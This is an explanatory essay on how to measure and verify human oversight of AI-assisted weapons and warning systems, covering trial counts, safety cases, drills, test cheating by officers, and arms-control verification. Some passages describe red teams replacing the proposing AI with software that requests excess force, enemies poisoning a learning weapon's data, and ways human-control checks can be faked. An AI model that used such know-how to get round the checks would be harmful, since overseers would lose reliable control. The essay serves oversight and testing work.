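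A test should therefore report both d′ and c. An unbiased holder isn't necessarily the right one. A principal who considers a false response nine times as bad as a missed attack would want a c of about 0.86 in this test, so testers need to know the principal's priorities before grading anybody. They could also give crews the same mix of alarms under two marking schemes, one penalising missed attacks heavily and the other penalising false responses. If c changes but d′ doesn't, the crew's behaviour depends on what its superiors reward.

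### How many trials are enough

Failures in a good system should be rare, so measuring their rate takes many trials. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. Therefore, n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 such trials, the rate could still be about 3%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if one fails.

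Testers need 3,000 false alarms to support the claim about false responses, and 3,000 simulated attacks to support the same claim about missed attacks. If 20 officers each faced one planted false alarm a week, the false alarms alone would take almost three years.

The trials would also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Officers who share an instructor, a display and a set of habits tend to make the same mistakes. If 30 officers judge 100 alarms each, and each officer's results are even slightly correlated with one another (0.05), the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 500 independent ones.

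Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If a principal will accept one wrongful engagement in a century, and the system raises 50 false alarms a year, the holder must let through no more than 1 in 5,000 of them. Testing whether the holder meets that limit would take about 15,000 trials with no false alarm let through.

### A number for accidents but not for decisions

According to the Department of Defense, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation of an American weapon in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

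Engineers argue for the first figure from the weapon's design, because establishing it by testing alone would take about three billion weapon lifetimes without a failure. Critical parts sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, and two independent switches must open before current can reach them. If each switch had a one in a million chance of opening by accident, the chance of both doing so would be one in a trillion. In a fire, other components fail early and disable the weapon before the barrier gives way.

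The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), in its 2021 version, contains the corresponding rule for deliberate acts. It requires "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately launching a nuclear weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority", but attaches no probability to that standard. There also seems to be no public limit on how often a president, commander or crew may respond to a false warning.

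It is partly reasonable to set a numerical failure limit for a switch but not for the person who operates it. Two officers at the same display lack the physical independence of two switches that need different signals. Engineers can define a detonation precisely, but whether a response was a mistake depends on what the principal would have wanted. Still, the risk of human error remains when no one puts a number on it. A government that limits a switch's failure rate to one in a billion but has no figure for its operator knows much less about the whole system's reliability than the switch's figure suggests.

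### What other methods can add

Operational test and evaluation puts ordinary crews and production equipment through realistic missions. It can catch mismatches between people and machines that laboratory tests miss, provided testers join early enough to change the design. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Pentagon testing policies were not fully consistent with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product, and continuing to collect user feedback. User feedback is especially important for a system with a human check, because the crew may know that a warning light is useless long before engineers do.

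Personnel reliability screening assesses the people who hold this authority before any alarm sounds. According to the Department of Defense, people who work with American nuclear weapons undergo a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their records and qualifications, and an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating them and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. Screening can keep out someone who is unstable or disloyal, but it doesn't measure how well a stable, loyal officer judges an ambiguous radar track. It may also encourage officers to hide stress or illness to keep their jobs. And a programme that looks for loyalty could screen out people who ask awkward questions, as Major Hering did.

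Logs take less work to gather than drills take to run, and many systems collect them automatically. Evaluators often look at the override rate, which is how often the holder rejects the machine's proposals. This rate doesn't show whether the holder rejects the right ones. If 1% of a targeting system's proposals are wrong, a holder who judges every proposal correctly will reject 1% of them, but so will a holder who rejects every hundredth proposal without looking and catches only 1% of the mistakes.

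Decision times are no better on their own. Five seconds may be plenty for a clear case, and a two-minute pause may mean the holder was busy at another screen. If supervisors demand at least 30 seconds of review, operators can wait 30 seconds before clicking. Very short times rule out careful review, and a sudden fall in override rates can show that something has changed. But a log can measure judgement only when someone knows the right answer for each case. Planted cases have known answers, so mixing them into ordinary work makes the rest of the log more useful.

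Wargames can include people who never sit at a console, such as political leaders and allied officers. They are good at revealing when two parties understood a rule differently or had opposite reasons to act. A game takes days and produces only a few decisions per group of players, so wargames can reveal possible failures but can't be used to estimate how often they would happen.

Red teams try to defeat the human check. They might fake a sensor reading, impersonate a commander, or replace the AI that proposes responses with software that sometimes asks for more force than the rules allow. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy trials were enough to expose a serious weakness, but even if the screeners had stopped every attempt, the result would have supported only a failure rate below about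 4%, and only for the tricks the testers had thought of.

An outside audit can show whether anyone does this work at all. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counted 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. According to KJZZ, officials on six of the ten projects GAO surveyed had identified risks in using them in operations. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished in April, four years after the plan came out. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. But GAO checked whether the department had followed its own guidance, so its audit doesn't measure how often an operator would catch a wrong proposal.

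### A safety case for a veto holder

No single method is enough, but a safety case can combine the results of several. It is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil installation after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and it also requires them for military equipment.

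For an air-defence system under a human veto, the main claim might be that it fires at no more than 1% of false alarms, with a named software version in a named area. A separate argument would have to cover real attacks that the holder wrongly stops. The argument about false alarms could run as follows:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm reaches a holder with time to answer | Timed drills, some with the link jammed | An enemy finds a new way to cut the link |
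| The holder has information that exposes a false alarm | Planted faults, including ones the display can't reveal | Nobody thought to plant the fault that occurs |
| The holder can interpret that information | d′ in drills | Combat is more tiring and confusing |
| The holder wants what the principal wants | c in drills, and a review of rewards and penalties | Nobody's life depends on a drill |
| The stop command works | Hardware tests | Battle damage |
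| Nothing important has changed since the tests | Records of updates and crew changes | A supplier changes something without reporting it |

Writing out the argument makes it easier to see how reliable each step must be. If each of the first five steps fails for 1% of false alarms, independently of the others, about 5% get through and the claim is false. In the 1,000-alarm example, the holder failed to answer a fifth of all alarms, so the argument would fail at its first step.

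The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the holder wants what the principal wants. Testers can measure c precisely in a drill and still learn little about where the cut-off will be when a missile may be heading for the holder's own battery. More drills won't fix this, because no drill puts the battery in real danger. Designers can make the argument depend less on this assumption, for example with a lock that stays closed until a second headquarters, out of the missile's reach, confirms the target, but this would add another communications link that could fail.

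A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, looked for evidence to confirm this, and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

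### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests, some by texting answers to one another. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch officers, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it.

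The pass mark was 90%, and most of these officers could probably have reached it without cheating. But according to Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, commanders had used perfect scores to decide whom to promote. This put an honest officer who averaged 95% at a disadvantage against colleagues who shared the answers. As commanders gave the scores more weight, the scores became a worse measure of who knew the job.

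The same thing could happen with planted alarms. Three thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the crews didn't know which alarms were planted. A friendly exercise planner could tell them, and a commander whose career depended on the unit's score would have little reason to investigate.

After the scandal the Air Force made the monthly tests pass-or-fail, which removed the reward for a perfect score. Alarm tests could take a similar approach, with outsiders running them unannounced and the results used mainly to improve displays, rules and training. A commander must still be able to remove an officer who keeps approving obvious mistakes, but ranking everyone else by score would bring back the reason to cheat.

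Organisations have similar incentives. In 2002 the Pentagon ran a large exercise called Millennium Challenge, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sank 16 American warships early on. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had some justification, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the plan. Even so, a victory after restarting from a defeat is poor evidence that the plan works.

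The Pentagon's division for responsible AI also has two aims that can conflict. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. But if an assessment finds that operators can't catch a system's mistakes, it should reduce trust and slow adoption. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Staff who heard that would not expect leaders to welcome a test that delayed a weapon.

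### Drills, rare attacks and new software

People behave differently when they know or suspect that an alarm is a drill. A false response in a drill kills nobody, so the operator's F is just the points the examiner deducts, and M is just as artificial. Some operators will fire too readily because it is only an exercise, while others will be unusually careful because someone is watching.

Real attacks are also far rarer than simulated ones, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later attributed most of this effect to a greater tendency to answer that no tool was present, rather than to a reduced ability to spot one.

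Some change of that kind is rational. If one alarm in 100 is real and both mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off for a holder with a d′ of 2.56 is a c of about 1.79. The holder would then respond to 30% of real attacks and 0.1% of false alarms. Training the same holder on drills in which half of the alarms are attacks could lead them to fire far too often in the field. But a realistic drill would include only one attack in every 100 alarms. Testers could use balanced drills to measure d′, and longer, more realistic ones to find out where the holder sets the cut-off.

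Software updates make earlier test results less useful. If the supplier updates a system every three months, a three-year test will cover a dozen versions, and the clean trials from one version count towards the next only if the update changed nothing relevant. The holder's experience also goes out of date. A crew may have learned that the old software mistook flocks of birds for drones, and may keep distrusting those alarms after an update has fixed that error and introduced a different one.

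Strategic Command's instruction addresses a slower version of this problem. As Hayes explains, a first round of tests estimates a weapon's reliability, and later rounds check each year whether that reliability has fallen by more than a set amount. The same approach would suit a human check, but testers would need about 800 trials after every update to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate had risen from 1% to 2%. In practice, they might replay the old planted alarms first and repeat the full test only if the results differed.

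A system that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, because it may have no clear point at which a new version begins. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification may become less certain once such a weapon faces conditions the tests didn't cover. An enemy could also feed it misleading data to change what it learns. The simplest protection is to freeze the software between tests, though the weapon would then adapt more slowly to new enemy tactics.

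Official schedules for assessing AI are slow, given that developers release new models many times a year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. A warning system used by only a few dozen officers could therefore fall outside the required assessments, however serious its mistakes.

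NSPM-11 set a shorter deadline. It gave the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. No published version had been found by early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because the White House asked them to submit the methods for review and publish them only "where appropriate".

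It is also unclear whether the methods cover the operator. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", a definition testers could apply to software alone. But it also calls for systems to be controllable. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the standard as requiring that a system be "severable the moment it goes wrong". Testers can't establish that without measuring how quickly a person notices a problem.

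### Whether a rival could check

A way to verify human control would help two rivals who would each keep it if they trusted the other to do the same. Inspectors would have to find out what happens if no human acts.

Proving that a weapon had no human controller is easier than proving that it had one. In July 2026 an AI drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The wreckage contained a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire. An antenna would not have proved that a person was in control, because the drone might never have used it. Similarly, a launch half a second after an alarm rules out a human decision, but a launch after 30 seconds does not prove one, because a program can be written to wait that long.

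Inspectors examining the AI itself would have no equivalent of the neutron measurements used to tell Soviet missiles apart. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Private companies lead much of the development, and the technology can change faster than diplomats negotiate. The United States and Russia also have no current nuclear treaty to build on, since New START, which limited their warheads, expired in February 2026.

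Inspectors could, however, check whether a human was involved without understanding the AI. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and did. The state would compute a short code, or cryptographic hash, from the record and give only the code to a treaty organisation. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. After a suspicious strike, inspectors could ask for the original record and confirm that nobody had altered it, without seeing any other military secrets.

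The hash proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true when the state made it. A government could stage a recording of an officer pressing a button, or leave some engagements out. The method works only after weapons have fired, so it would be useless for a nuclear launch system that a state hopes never to use. Inspectors could examine the keys and wiring in a launch centre and watch a drill, but they couldn't rule out a hidden bypass or a software change the following week. Few governments would allow an inspection thorough enough to find a bypass, because the rival could also learn from it how to disable the system.

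Confidence-building measures are a more modest option, reducing risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits that inspectors enforce. Horowitz and colleagues proposed them for military AI in 2020, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that they may suit the present better than a treaty. Two rival governments could describe how they plant false alarms, what counts as a failure and how soon they retest after an update, while keeping the results secret. Either government could lie, but if it described its tests in detail, it would have to keep the story consistent for years, and its officers would have to answer technical questions from people who run similar tests.
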